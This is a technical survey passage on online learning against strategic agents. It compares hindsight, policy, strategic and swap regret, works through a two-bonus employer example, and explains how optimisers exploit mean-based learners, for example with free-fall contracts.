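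The principal affects what the agent learns by paying it to try options, so the payment needed to induce a given choice keeps changing. Liu and Ratliff nevertheless achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for an agent who knows its own values. Their principal sometimes pays for options it has already found to be bad, because this makes later searches for the right payment easier. If the agent also experiments at random, with a probability that falls over time, their bound is of order T^(2/3).

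This agent's responses depend on history, but the agent doesn't choose them to influence later payments. The principal knows the agent's decision rule and can rely on it. A strategic agent could act as if its average for the principal's preferred option were lower than it is. It would then receive a larger payment for choosing that option, and the principal could not check the true average.

### Noise, drift and corruption

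Bandit theorists have long dealt with misleading data, most often in the form of noise, but guarantees against noise don't protect a learner from lies. Suppose effort in the two-bonus example succeeds only 90% of the time. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, the chance that an honest worker fails 58 or more times in 100 rounds is less than 1 in 10^20, so a learner that faces only noise can safely ignore it. The lying worker, however, produces the same record on purpose at a cost of only 5.8.

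Rewards may also drift, as when demand for a product changes with the seasons. A learner can cope with slow drift by giving more weight to recent observations. This is easier because the seasons change at the same pace whatever the learner does, whereas a strategic agent can change its behaviour suddenly, when that will affect the learner most. For contracts, even drift that isn't strategic needs more work, and Poiani and colleagues list agents whose costs change slowly among the cases still to be studied.

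Corruption is the closest of the three to strategic lying. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) studies rewards that are mostly random but that an opponent sometimes alters. In one example, click fraud, bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it to make it look unpopular. The corruption in a round is the largest change the opponent makes to any option's reward, and C is the sum over all rounds.

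Standard algorithms can fail even when C is small, because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations. For example, active arm elimination, a relative of UCB, tries the options in rotation and drops one when its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. An opponent can get the best option dropped by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds. The learner never tries that option again, so regret grows in proportion to T.

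The basic remedy is to widen the intervals. If the total corruption is at most C, it can shift the average of n observations by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add C/n to each interval's margin, so that the interval still contains the true mean. The rest of the proof then holds, and the regret bound rises by an amount proportional to C.

Some damage of this size is unavoidable. Suppose one of two options is better by 1 in every round, but the opponent makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

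A learner who does not know C can run several copies of the algorithm and choose one at random in each round, using some copies much less often than others. A copy used in one round out of 64 encounters only about 1/64 of the corruption. The rarely used copies learn slowly but are robust to corruption, so when one of them drops an option, the faster copies drop it too. This method multiplies the damage from C by further factors, including the number of options and 1/Δ. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) improves on this method with another algorithm that does not need to know C.

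In this model, the opponent alters the rewards before knowing which option the learner has drawn, so some of the corruption is wasted on options the learner didn't draw. A worker, by contrast, sees the bonus before deciding whether to make an effort, and can refuse only in the rounds where refusing will influence the learner.

### Options that compete to be chosen

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) studies strategic options. Each option wants the learner to choose it as often as possible and can alter its own rewards by a limited total amount. For example, a restaurant might give some customers discounts so that a review site recommends it more often. If the options' limits add up to B, ordinary UCB has regret of order max{B, K ln T}, and so do two other standard algorithms.

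An option that is worse than the best by Δ has to add about nΔ to its rewards to look equally good over n plays. A budget of B therefore lasts for about B/Δ plays. The learner loses Δ on each of them, or about B in total. Under UCB, an option does best to spend its entire budget the first time the learner chooses it, whatever the other options do. In simulations with three options and 10,000 rounds, regret rose roughly in proportion to the total budget.

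The result assumes that nobody makes the best option look worse. This is reasonable for restaurants, since each controls only its own offers and the best one has no reason to look bad. But the worker in the two-bonus example controls the results of both bonuses and wants the employer's best one to look bad. This takes much less manipulation than making an inferior option look good. The learner keeps playing an inferior option that looks too good, so new data correct the mistake, but it gets no new data about the best option once it stops playing it. Feng, Parkes and Xu note that an opponent who can alter any option's rewards can cause regret proportional to T with a budget of only about ln T.

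### When the agent chooses how much to lie

Corruption-robust methods bound the learner's loss in terms of C, but they do not limit C. In the two-bonus example, each refusal changes the employer's profit by 0.7, so 58 refusals give C = 40.6. Suppose the employer allows for exactly this amount of corruption. It alternates between the two bonuses and drops the less profitable one when their intervals no longer overlap. The example has no noise, so the margin after n rounds at a bonus is 40.6/n. The worker, who values all rounds equally, could respond in several ways.

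| Worker's plan | Rounds at 0.7 | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make an effort | 204 | 181.6 | 618.4 |
| Refuse 58 times at 0.3 | 305 | 216.2 | 537.4 |
| Refuse at 0.3 until the employer drops it | 729 | 364.5 | 218.7 |

These margins work well against the lie they were designed for. With 58 refusals, the worker gains 34.6 over an honest worker, compared with 314.2 under explore-then-commit. But the worker can refuse more often, and gives up only 0.1 with each extra refusal. After 271 refusals (C = 189.7), the employer drops the low bonus and pays the high one for the remaining 458 rounds.

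The employer could allow for more lying by setting C to 75, which would make the intervals so wide that no number of refusals could get the low bonus dropped within 1,000 rounds. However, it would then have to pay even an honest worker the high bonus 376 times before ruling that bonus out. The worker could also still gain by lying, since 72 refusals would keep the employer alternating until the end.

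It may be reasonable to assume a corruption budget C in advance for an outside adversary, but a strategic agent chooses how much to lie based partly on the learner's algorithm. It will keep lying as long as it gains more from the better terms than it loses by lying. If this makes C grow in proportion to T, a regret bound proportional to C also grows in proportion to T and no longer protects the learner.

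## How to measure regret when the agent reacts

Unlike the work on corrupted rewards, adversarial bandit theory assumes no limit on lying. Its algorithms keep hindsight regret low even when an opponent chooses all the rewards. Low hindsight regret doesn't protect the principal, because this measure leaves out most of the loss a lie causes.

### Bandits with arbitrary rewards

In the simplest version, which Slivkins describes, the opponent chooses every option's reward in every round before the game begins. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) allows a stronger opponent, who knows the learner's algorithm and sets each round's rewards after seeing what happened in earlier rounds. This opponent doesn't know which option the learner will randomly draw next.

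The random draw is essential. UCB makes no random choices, so an opponent who knows the rule can predict which option it will choose next and set the reward to zero for that option alone. Nedelec and colleagues note that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T when the rewards are arbitrary.

The standard algorithm for this problem is EXP3, which gives each option a weight and chooses options with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose an employer offers a bonus with probability 0.25 and earns 0.3 from it. EXP3 credits that bonus with 0.3/0.25 = 1.2 and every other bonus with zero. Since the bonus is offered a quarter of the time, its credit averages 0.3, which is its actual payoff in that round. The learner then multiplies each weight by exp(η × credit), where η is a small number, about √(ln K/(KT)).

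EXP3 has hindsight regret of at most order √(KT log K). Slivkins points out that this is slightly better than the bound for UCB, which has log T in place of log K, even though the EXP3 bound holds without any assumptions about where the rewards come from.

The guarantee holds even if the worker sees the bonus before responding, because what the worker would do at each bonus determines both of the employer's possible payoffs before the employer draws a bonus. The guarantee therefore also holds however the worker lies.

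*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the bound as √(7KT ln K), which is 98.5 for two bonuses and 1,000 rounds. Suppose the employer in the two-bonus example uses EXP3 and the worker never makes an effort for 0.3. Always offering 0.7 would have earned the employer 300, so it earns at least 201.5 on average. That requires offering the high bonus in at least 671 rounds, which gives the worker at least 335. An honest worker would get at most 198.5, because the employer would then earn at least 601.5 of the 800 available. The worker therefore gains by lying, even though the employer's regret stays within its bound.

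### One game, two benchmarks

The same problem arises with the explore-then-commit employer and the worker who refuses 58 times. Calculating hindsight regret requires knowing what the worker would have done at both bonuses in every round, though the employer offered only one per round. Suppose the worker always makes an effort for 0.7, but does so for 0.3 only in the first 42 rounds. Given those responses, always offering 0.7 would have earned 300 and always offering 0.3 would have earned 29.4. The employer earned 299.4, so its hindsight regret is 0.6.

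An honest worker would have made an effort for a bonus of 0.3 in all 1,000 rounds, earning the employer 700. The employer's strategic regret is its shortfall from that amount, which is 400.6. Trying the high bonus for 100 rounds accounts for 40 of it, since the employer would have lost that much even with an honest worker. The worker's lie accounts for the other 360.6.

Hindsight regret doesn't account for the worker's deception because it is calculated as if the worker would have refused the low bonus anyway, when the worker refused only because the employer was learning.

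### Opponents who react to the learner

Bandit theorists noticed a related problem outside the principal-agent setting. An opponent is oblivious if the rewards it sets do not depend on the learner's choices, and adaptive if they may depend on the learner's earlier choices. Low hindsight regret is possible in both cases. *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016) cites a regret bound for the EXP3.P algorithm of order √(KT log K), which holds with high probability even against an adaptive opponent.

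Arora, Dekel and Tewari question whether low hindsight regret means much against an adaptive opponent. Let r_t(x(1), …, x(t)) be the learner's payoff in round t, which may depend on all its choices so far. For a fixed alternative x, hindsight regret is the expected sum over all rounds of

r_t(x(1), …, x(t−1), x) − r_t(x(1), …, x(t)),

with x chosen to make the sum as large as possible. The left-hand term describes a strange situation in which the opponent reacts to the learner's actual choices while the learner secretly plays x. No learner could ever have received that payoff.

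A learner can lower its hindsight regret by making the alternatives worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari remark that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". For example, suppose the opponent responds to a certain action by setting the reward for every action to zero in the next round. A learner who keeps repeating that action has almost no regret, since no other action would have earned a reward either.

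Minimising hindsight regret can also rule out cooperation. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players keep their hindsight regret low, they settle on defection and each gets 0.2 per round. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move each get 0.6, but their hindsight regret grows in proportion to T, because each could have gained by defecting if the other had kept cooperating regardless.

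Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose policy regret instead. It is the expected sum of

r_t(x, x, …, x) − r_t(x(1), …, x(t)),

again for the best x. The comparison is now with a learner who had played x from the start, and the opponent reacts to that history. For an oblivious opponent, the earlier choices make no difference, so policy regret and hindsight regret are equal.

### Opponents with long and short memories

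No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first move. Let y be an option that the learner chooses first with probability p. Every reward is 1 in round 1. From round 2 on, the opponent sets every option's reward to 0 if the learner started with y, and to 1 otherwise. A learner who had always played another option would have received 1 in every later round, so the expected policy regret is about pT. Hindsight regret is zero because all options give the same reward in any given round.

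To behave like this opponent, a real worker would have to turn down profitable work forever because of one early offer. The theorem rules out a guarantee against all opponents, but it does not by itself show what a self-interested agent would do.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe an opponent that exploits its knowledge of EXP3. The opponent simulates EXP3 and sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it next. With K options, the probabilities drift towards equality and the learner loses about 1/K per round. If the learner had always chosen the same option, that option's probability in the simulation would have become low, and so would its loss.

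Low policy regret is possible if the opponent's memory is limited, so that the payoffs depend only on the learner's current choice and the previous m choices. The learner divides the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and plays the same option throughout each batch. It then gives the batch's average payoff to an ordinary bandit algorithm, which treats the batch as one round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current option, so the payoffs from then on are the same as if the learner had always played it.

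If the bandit algorithm has hindsight regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the bandit algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, multiplied by τ because each batch lasts τ rounds. The middle term covers the m rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent still remembers the previous option, and the last term covers an incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches reduce the middle term but give the algorithm fewer observations. If R(J) is of order J^q, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)). For EXP3, q is 1/2, so the rate is T^(2/3).

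This slows learning considerably. With two options, a million rounds and an opponent who remembers 10 rounds, the best batch length is about 345. The bound is then about 87,000, compared with about 3,100 for EXP3's bound on hindsight regret over the same rounds.

The rate of T^(2/3) is close to the best possible. If a learner loses some payoff each time it switches options, its payoff depends on its previous choice, as it would against an opponent that remembers one round. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for this problem when losses can be arbitrarily large. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) extends the bound, up to logarithmic factors, to losses between 0 and 1. The title of *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives the exact rate as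 (T/log T)^(2/3). A learner that sees the payoffs of all K options in every round can achieve lower regret, of order √(T log K), because it doesn't have to switch to learn.

Faster rates are also possible if the opponent is more predictable. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves policy regret of order √T, up to logarithms, against an opponent whose response to the learner's last m strategies follows a fixed rule and changes only slightly when those strategies change slightly. The learner can then estimate the rule. It keeps the same strategy for a long stretch and abandons it once the data contradict the model used to choose it.

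Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed memory limit of m rounds is often unrealistic in repeated games. A change in round 1 can alter the opponent's next move, and so the history both players see later, with effects that last far longer than m rounds. Even an opponent who remembers only one round can use its own moves to carry information forward from earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of old events fades exponentially, and they compare the learner with both fixed actions and strategies that react to the opponent.

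Neither kind of forgetfulness prevents the lie in the two-bonus example. The employer already offers each bonus in a batch of 100 rounds, and the worker refuses for most of the low-bonus batch. The worker can do this without remembering any earlier offers, and the lie is profitable because the worker cares about later ones.

### When low regret of both kinds is possible

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner sometimes cannot keep both hindsight regret and policy regret low. In the paper's example, a learner has two actions, A and B. After playing A twice in a row, it gets 1/2 for playing A again or 1 for playing B. In every other situation it gets nothing.

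Always playing A earns about T/2, and no other sequence does better in the long run. But B would have earned 1 in nearly every round, so the hindsight regret is about T/2. A learner who repeats A, A, B earns only T/3. Its policy regret is T/6, but its hindsight regret is zero because, given the same history, always playing B would also have earned T/3 and always playing A would have earned less. Playing B uses up the credit that the learner built up by playing A, and hindsight regret does not account for the need to rebuild it.

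If both players use stable learning algorithms with low hindsight regret, the conflict disappears and both also have low policy regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call an algorithm stable if changing the other player's last m actions has little effect on its choices. The result holds at least when policy regret counts only the reaction to the last m rounds. EXP3 is stable, with a total change in its choices of order m√T over the game.

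This result applies to an opponent who is also learning and adjusts gradually. Liu and colleagues object that this assumption makes the opponent nearly insensitive to recent events. The worker in the two-bonus example does not adjust gradually, since it plans a sudden change after round 42.

### A lie planned in advance

Amin and colleagues argue that even policy regret is inadequate for a seller facing a strategic buyer. Their deceptive buyer can decide before the game to accept only low prices. Its responses then do not depend on the seller's earlier prices, which makes it technically oblivious. Policy regret therefore equals hindsight regret and stays small despite the seller's losses.

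The lying worker described above is oblivious in the same way. Its response depends only on the round and the current bonus, not on previous offers, so the employer's policy regret is also 0.6.

A small change to the worker's plan would produce a very different policy regret. Suppose the worker would have resumed making an effort for 0.3 if the employer had offered it in every round for more than 100 rounds. Always offering 0.3 would then have earned the employer 659.4, and its policy regret would be 360. The explore-then-commit employer never offers 0.3 after round 100, so it sees the same responses and earns the same amount under both plans. The worker also earns the same under both, so it has no reason to prefer either.

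Policy regret therefore depends on what the worker would have done in situations that never arose. That dependence is reasonable if the opponent's reactions are fixed and the learner could have discovered them. But a strategic agent chooses its reactions after seeing the learner's algorithm, and would have reacted differently to a different one. For example, the worker would have gained nothing by refusing an employer who had committed to 0.3 for the whole game.

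### Strategic regret

Strategic regret takes this into account by replacing the agent's plan as well as the principal's. Haghtalab and colleagues define it as the largest value, over all fixed terms x, of the expected sum over all rounds of

u(x, b(x)) − u(x(t), y(t)),

where b(x) is the agent's best response to x in the current round, with ties broken in the principal's favour. The responses y(t) are the ones the agent really gives, which may be lies. If the agent's payoffs change from round to round, b(x) changes with them.

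Amin and colleagues proposed measuring a seller's regret against what it would earn from an honest buyer. They assume the worst about the buyer's values, but they assume that the buyer maximises its own payoff.

Minimizing strategic regret and minimizing hindsight regret can require opposite actions, even when the agents are myopic. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter whose operator chooses between two rules. The senders see the rule and alter their emails to suit it. The error rates depend on both the rule in use and the rule the senders prepared for.

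| | Emails adapted to rule 1 | Emails adapted to rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors under rule 1 | 20% | 90% |
| Errors under rule 2 | 5% | 25% |

Rule 1 is the better choice because its error rate is 20% once senders adapt to it, compared with 25% for rule 2. But an operator who always uses rule 1 has hindsight regret of 0.15 per round, since rule 2 would have made fewer errors on the same emails. An operator who always uses rule 2 has no hindsight regret, but their error rate is 5 percentage points higher than necessary. Chen and colleagues prove that in this example, any sequence of choices that keeps one kind of regret sublinear makes the other grow in proportion to T.

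### Is an honest agent a fair standard?

The main objection to strategic regret is that a principal who is still learning may be unable to make the agent act honestly. An employer who always offered 0.3 would earn 700 from the worker in the example, whose effort costs 0.2, but nothing from a worker whose effort costs 0.5. The benchmark of 700 is therefore what an employer could earn if it already knew the cost. Since the first worker can imitate the second, a large strategic regret might mean only that the employer lacks information it can't obtain.

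Several results support this objection. Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's worst-case strategic regret must grow at least in proportion to the buyer's effective horizon. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) concludes that when both players plan for the long term, repeated interaction alone is generally not enough for an uninformed player to earn its Stackelberg value. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) finds this value unachievable in its setting, where the follower also uses a learning algorithm, and adopts a weaker benchmark.

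These results describe the worst case, and many games are easier. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) instead averages over games and finds that in most games an uninformed leader can learn effectively against a fully informed follower.

The benchmark is also reasonable, because a seller who knew the buyer's values could earn that revenue from the same self-interested buyer by committing to one price. Amin and colleagues point out that if a seller posts the same price in every round, the buyer's best response is to be truthful. In the two-bonus example, an employer who knew the cost of effort could likewise commit to 0.3 and earn 700. Strategic regret measures what the employer loses by having to learn the cost from someone with a reason to conceal it.

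The benchmark also depends only on the players' payoffs and the terms available, so it does not fall when the agent refuses good offers or the learner provokes bad responses. If the employer could have offered any bonus, for example, the best fixed one would have been 0.2, just enough to cover the cost of effort. The benchmark would then be 800, and the same play would give a strategic regret of 500.6.

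Competition among agents can make a benchmark of this kind achievable. Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, study a principal who chooses among several agents in each round, such as a college endowment choosing a fund manager. They compare the principal's payoff with what it would have earned by guaranteeing the best agent a fixed contract for the whole game. They call the shortfall policy regret, but it is closer to strategic regret as defined here, because the agent would have responded optimally to the guaranteed contract.

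Their principal uses a bandit algorithm in which better results in one round can only raise an agent's chance of being chosen later. Agents then work at least as hard as they would under a guaranteed contract, because effort brings them future work as well as pay. The principal's average shortfall approaches zero over time if the agents are in an equilibrium where none reacts to the others' past actions. The worker in the two-bonus example, however, has no competitors and gains future pay by doing worse.

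A strategic regret of 400.6 therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm is bad. To judge the algorithm, we also need to know how low any algorithm could have kept strategic regret against the same agent. Maximin regret avoids this problem by using a lower benchmark, the best payoff the principal could have guaranteed if it had known the set of possible responses. Swap regret compares the learner's payoff with what it could have earned by replacing every use of an action with another action. It has the same weakness as hindsight regret unless the comparison also includes the opponent's reactions.

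| Notion | Comparison | Value in the two-bonus example | When it is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight regret | Best fixed bonus, with the worker's responses in each round unchanged | 0.6 | The responses do not depend on the learner's past or future choices |
| Policy regret | Best fixed bonus, with the worker following the same plan | 0.6, or 360 if the worker would have given in after 100 low offers | The opponent reacts by a fixed rule that it did not choose to mislead the learner |
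| Strategic regret | Best fixed bonus, with an honest worker | 400.6 | The agent pursues its own payoff and knows the algorithm, and one can estimate the lowest regret any algorithm could achieve |

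## Which learning rules a strategic player can exploit

In the two-bonus example, the employer lost money to a worker who knew how it learned. A different learning rule might have protected the employer. Game theorists study a general version of this problem, in which two players repeat a game. One player chooses its actions with a known learning algorithm, and the other, called the optimiser, plans its moves against that algorithm. In most of this work the agent is the learner and the principal is the optimiser, the reverse of the two-bonus example.

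### What every no-regret learner concedes

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimiser can secure about its Stackelberg value per round against any learner with low hindsight regret, without knowing which algorithm the learner uses. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, as if it had announced a commitment. Because that strategy never changes, the learner can keep its regret low only by choosing the best response in nearly every round.

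The learner may be indifferent between the response the optimiser wants and another one, so the optimiser adjusts its strategy slightly to make the response it wants better for the learner by some margin m. This is possible as long as no mix of the learner's other actions is always at least as good as that response. The adjustment lowers the optimiser's payoff in each round by an amount proportional to m. A learner whose regret over T rounds is Reg can then choose a different response in at most Reg/m rounds. The optimiser's average loss per round is therefore of the order of m + Reg/(mT), which is smallest when m is √(Reg/T).

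Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove this rate for a broad class of problems in which a principal faces a learning agent. If U* is the principal's Stackelberg value, its average payoff is at least

U* − O(√(Reg/T)),

where O(…) stands for a term of at most that order. If the agent's regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the principal may fall short of U* by something of the order of 0.1. Lin and Chen also give an example in which no principal can guarantee a better rate.

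### Learners who follow the best total so far

The optimiser can do much better than its Stackelberg value against some learners. Many common algorithms are mean-based, which means they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. In a game of T rounds, for example, a learner might play an action with probability at most 0.01 whenever its total is more than 0.01T behind another's. The value 0.01 must shrink towards zero as T grows. EXP3 is mean-based, and so is multiplicative weights, a similar algorithm for learners who see what every action would have earned.

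Deng and colleagues give a game in which the optimiser can exploit any mean-based learner. Each cell below lists the optimiser's payoff first, and the payoff of 0.1 stands for a small positive number.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner responds with Mid and the optimiser gets −2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, none of the learner's actions gives the optimiser more than 0 on average.

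Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the optimiser plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest total so far, starting with Left. A real mean-based algorithm would switch more gradually.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Totals afterwards for Left, Mid and Right | Optimiser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
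| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimiser earns 0.9 per round on average. From round 501 on, Mid is the learner's best response and would earn the learner 1 per round. But the first half left Mid's cumulative payoff so low that it reaches Right's only in the last round. The learner's hindsight regret is nevertheless zero, because it earned 0 in total and would also have earned 0 by always playing Mid or always playing Right.

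The same approach works with information instead of payoffs. In an example from Lin and Chen, an adviser knows which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two signals to a mean-based learner. In the first half of the game, signal 1 means state A and signal 2 means state B. The adviser then swaps the meanings, but the learner keeps relying on the old ones. The adviser earns about 0.5 per round, although its Stackelberg value is 0.

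### Contracts that drop to zero

An employer (the principal) can exploit a learning worker (the agent) in a similar way. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a successful project is worth 1 to the principal and the agent chooses among three levels of effort. Making no effort costs the agent nothing and never succeeds, moderate effort costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and full effort costs 1/2 and always succeeds.

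If the principal must offer the same payment for success in every round, its best choices are 1/3, just enough to induce moderate effort, and 2/3, just enough for full effort. Either one earns the principal 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose instead that the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing. A mean-based agent makes a full effort during those 600 rounds and earns about 1/6 per round, for a total of about 100. Moderate effort would have earned almost exactly as much, and no effort would have earned 0.

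Once the pay stops, each round of full effort would cost the agent 1/2, so the total for full effort almost immediately drops below the total for moderate effort, which falls by only 1/6 per round and takes 600 rounds to reach zero. The agent therefore exerts moderate effort without pay until the game ends. The principal earns about 200 in the first half and 300 in the second, or 500 in all. The agent finishes with about 0, whereas a constant payment of 2/3 would have given it 200.

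Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent falls through its actions after the pay stops. They prove that if projects can only succeed or fail, some free-fall contract is the best plan against a mean-based agent, and that the principal can compute it efficiently. With more than two outcomes, a more complicated plan is sometimes better.

An agent can sometimes benefit from using a learning algorithm that the principal can exploit. The best constant contract sometimes induces only low-effort, unproductive work because the principal would have to pay too much to get anything better. Under a free-fall contract, the principal plans to stop paying later, so it can pay more at first, and the agent then does much more valuable work. In a family of examples with n levels of effort, the principal's payoff is larger under the best free-fall contract than under the best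 constant one by a factor proportional to n, and the agent's payoff is larger by a factor proportional to log n. A more sophisticated learner would earn less in these examples because the principal would offer it only the best constant contract.

The principal has to know when the game will end. In the three-effort example, the agent would stop working after round 1,200, and if the principal still paid nothing, its average would fall back to 1/3 by round 1,500. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that as the range of possible end times widens, the advantage a changing contract can guarantee over a constant one shrinks towards zero.

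A free-fall contract also works only if the agent judges its actions by their past results. An agent who understood the new contract would stop working as soon as the pay stopped. The model is more plausible when the incentives are implicit, as when a new employee has to learn from experience what the boss rewards.

### Why low swap regret protects the learner

In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the learner's mistake shows up in its swap regret. Let a(t) be the learner's action in round t, and let r_t(a) be what action a would have earned in that round. Swap regret is the largest value of the sum over all rounds of

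r_t(π(a(t))) − r_t(a(t)),

where π is any rule that replaces each action with an action, such as "play Mid wherever you played Right, and leave the rest alone". That particular rule would have earned the learner another 450. Hindsight regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret grows more slowly than T, the optimiser's average payoff cannot stay above its Stackelberg value. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such a learner differs by keeping a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches from Left to Right, it starts a new record, in which Mid earns 1 per round and Right earns 0. The bad results from the first half of the game belong to Left's record, so they don't stop the learner from moving to Mid, where the optimiser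 gets −2 per round.

The proof of the general result groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the optimiser played some mix of its own actions. If the learner has no swap regret, its action in that group was a best response to that mix. The optimiser's average payoff in the group is therefore no more than it could have earned by committing to the mix, which is at most its Stackelberg value. Since this bound holds for every group, it also holds for the average over the whole game.

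Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for holding an optimiser to roughly its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm can have swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more over T rounds than its Stackelberg value would give it. Algorithms with low swap regret exist. For a learner with N actions who sees what each would have earned, Mansour and colleagues cite a swap regret bound of order √(TN log N).

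A learner with some swap regret left is almost as safe. Lin and Chen show that if the agent's swap regret is SReg, the principal's average payoff is at most

U* + O(SReg/T).

The proof changes the principal's strategy slightly, by an amount proportional to SReg/T, so that the agent's nearly optimal responses become exactly optimal. With the changed strategy, the principal can earn at most U*. If swap regret is 100 over 10,000 rounds, the principal might gain on the order of 0.01 per round from the agent's mistakes, but could lose on the order of 0.1. The possible loss is larger because the agent may occasionally make a choice that lowers its own payoff only a little but the principal's a lot.

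The constants in these bounds can be large. In an example from Hartline, the learner gains only a small amount ε by choosing the right action, while the optimiser gains 1 if the learner chooses the wrong one. If the learner's average swap regret is r, the optimiser can gain up to r/ε more than its Stackelberg value. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the learner has two actions and a total swap regret of √(2T ln 2) over T rounds. After about 14,000 rounds, the bound still allows for the learner choosing wrongly every time. The bound limits the optimiser's advantage to 0.1 only after about 1.4 million rounds.

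Low hindsight regret is enough in constant-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses, and in games where the learner has only two actions. A learner with two actions could replace both with the first, replace both with the second, or exchange them. Deng and colleagues point out that the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so it is low whenever they are.

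### Private information, several learners and budgets

An agent with private information needs stronger protection. Suppose a buyer's value for a good changes from round to round and the seller never sees it. Hartline reports an earlier finding that if such a buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, the seller can take the buyer's entire gain from trade. Mansour and colleagues show that even if the buyer runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible value, in some games the optimiser can still earn more than its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. They define a stricter measure, polytope swap regret, and keeping it low gives full protection, but the running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of possible private types.

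First-price auctions have simpler solutions. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) shows how a bidder can make any algorithm from a large, practical family safe against a strategic auctioneer. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) also studies how to make ordinary no-regret algorithms safe.

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an optimiser facing several learners at once may no longer be able to secure its Stackelberg value. In one example, two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, and the optimiser prefers the second. If the learners start with the first, neither ever regrets it, so they stay there and the optimiser gets 0 instead of 1.

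Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. The sellers can prevent this if they all use a particular set of algorithms, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every round. Collina and colleagues prove that no efficient method can avoid this difficulty in general, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

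According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), swap regret no longer determines which algorithms are safe when players have limited funds to spend over the game. The paper gives a different learning rule that limits the optimiser to its Stackelberg value in this setting.

### How hard it is to find the best exploit

Deng and colleagues describe planning against a mean-based learner as a steering problem. The learner's total payoffs for each action mark its position on a map, and each region of the map corresponds to one of its actions. Every move by the optimiser shifts this position, and the optimiser wants a path that spends as much time as possible in regions where the learner's response is profitable for the optimiser. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path, and Guruganesh and colleagues solved this problem for projects that either succeed or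 fail.

Finding the optimiser's best plan is intractable for games in general. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first proof, for a learner who always plays the action with the highest total. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held view that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. It left open whether the optimiser could efficiently find a plan only slightly worse than the best one. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, against multiplicative weights, an efficient optimiser must sometimes fall short of the best plan by an amount proportional to T.

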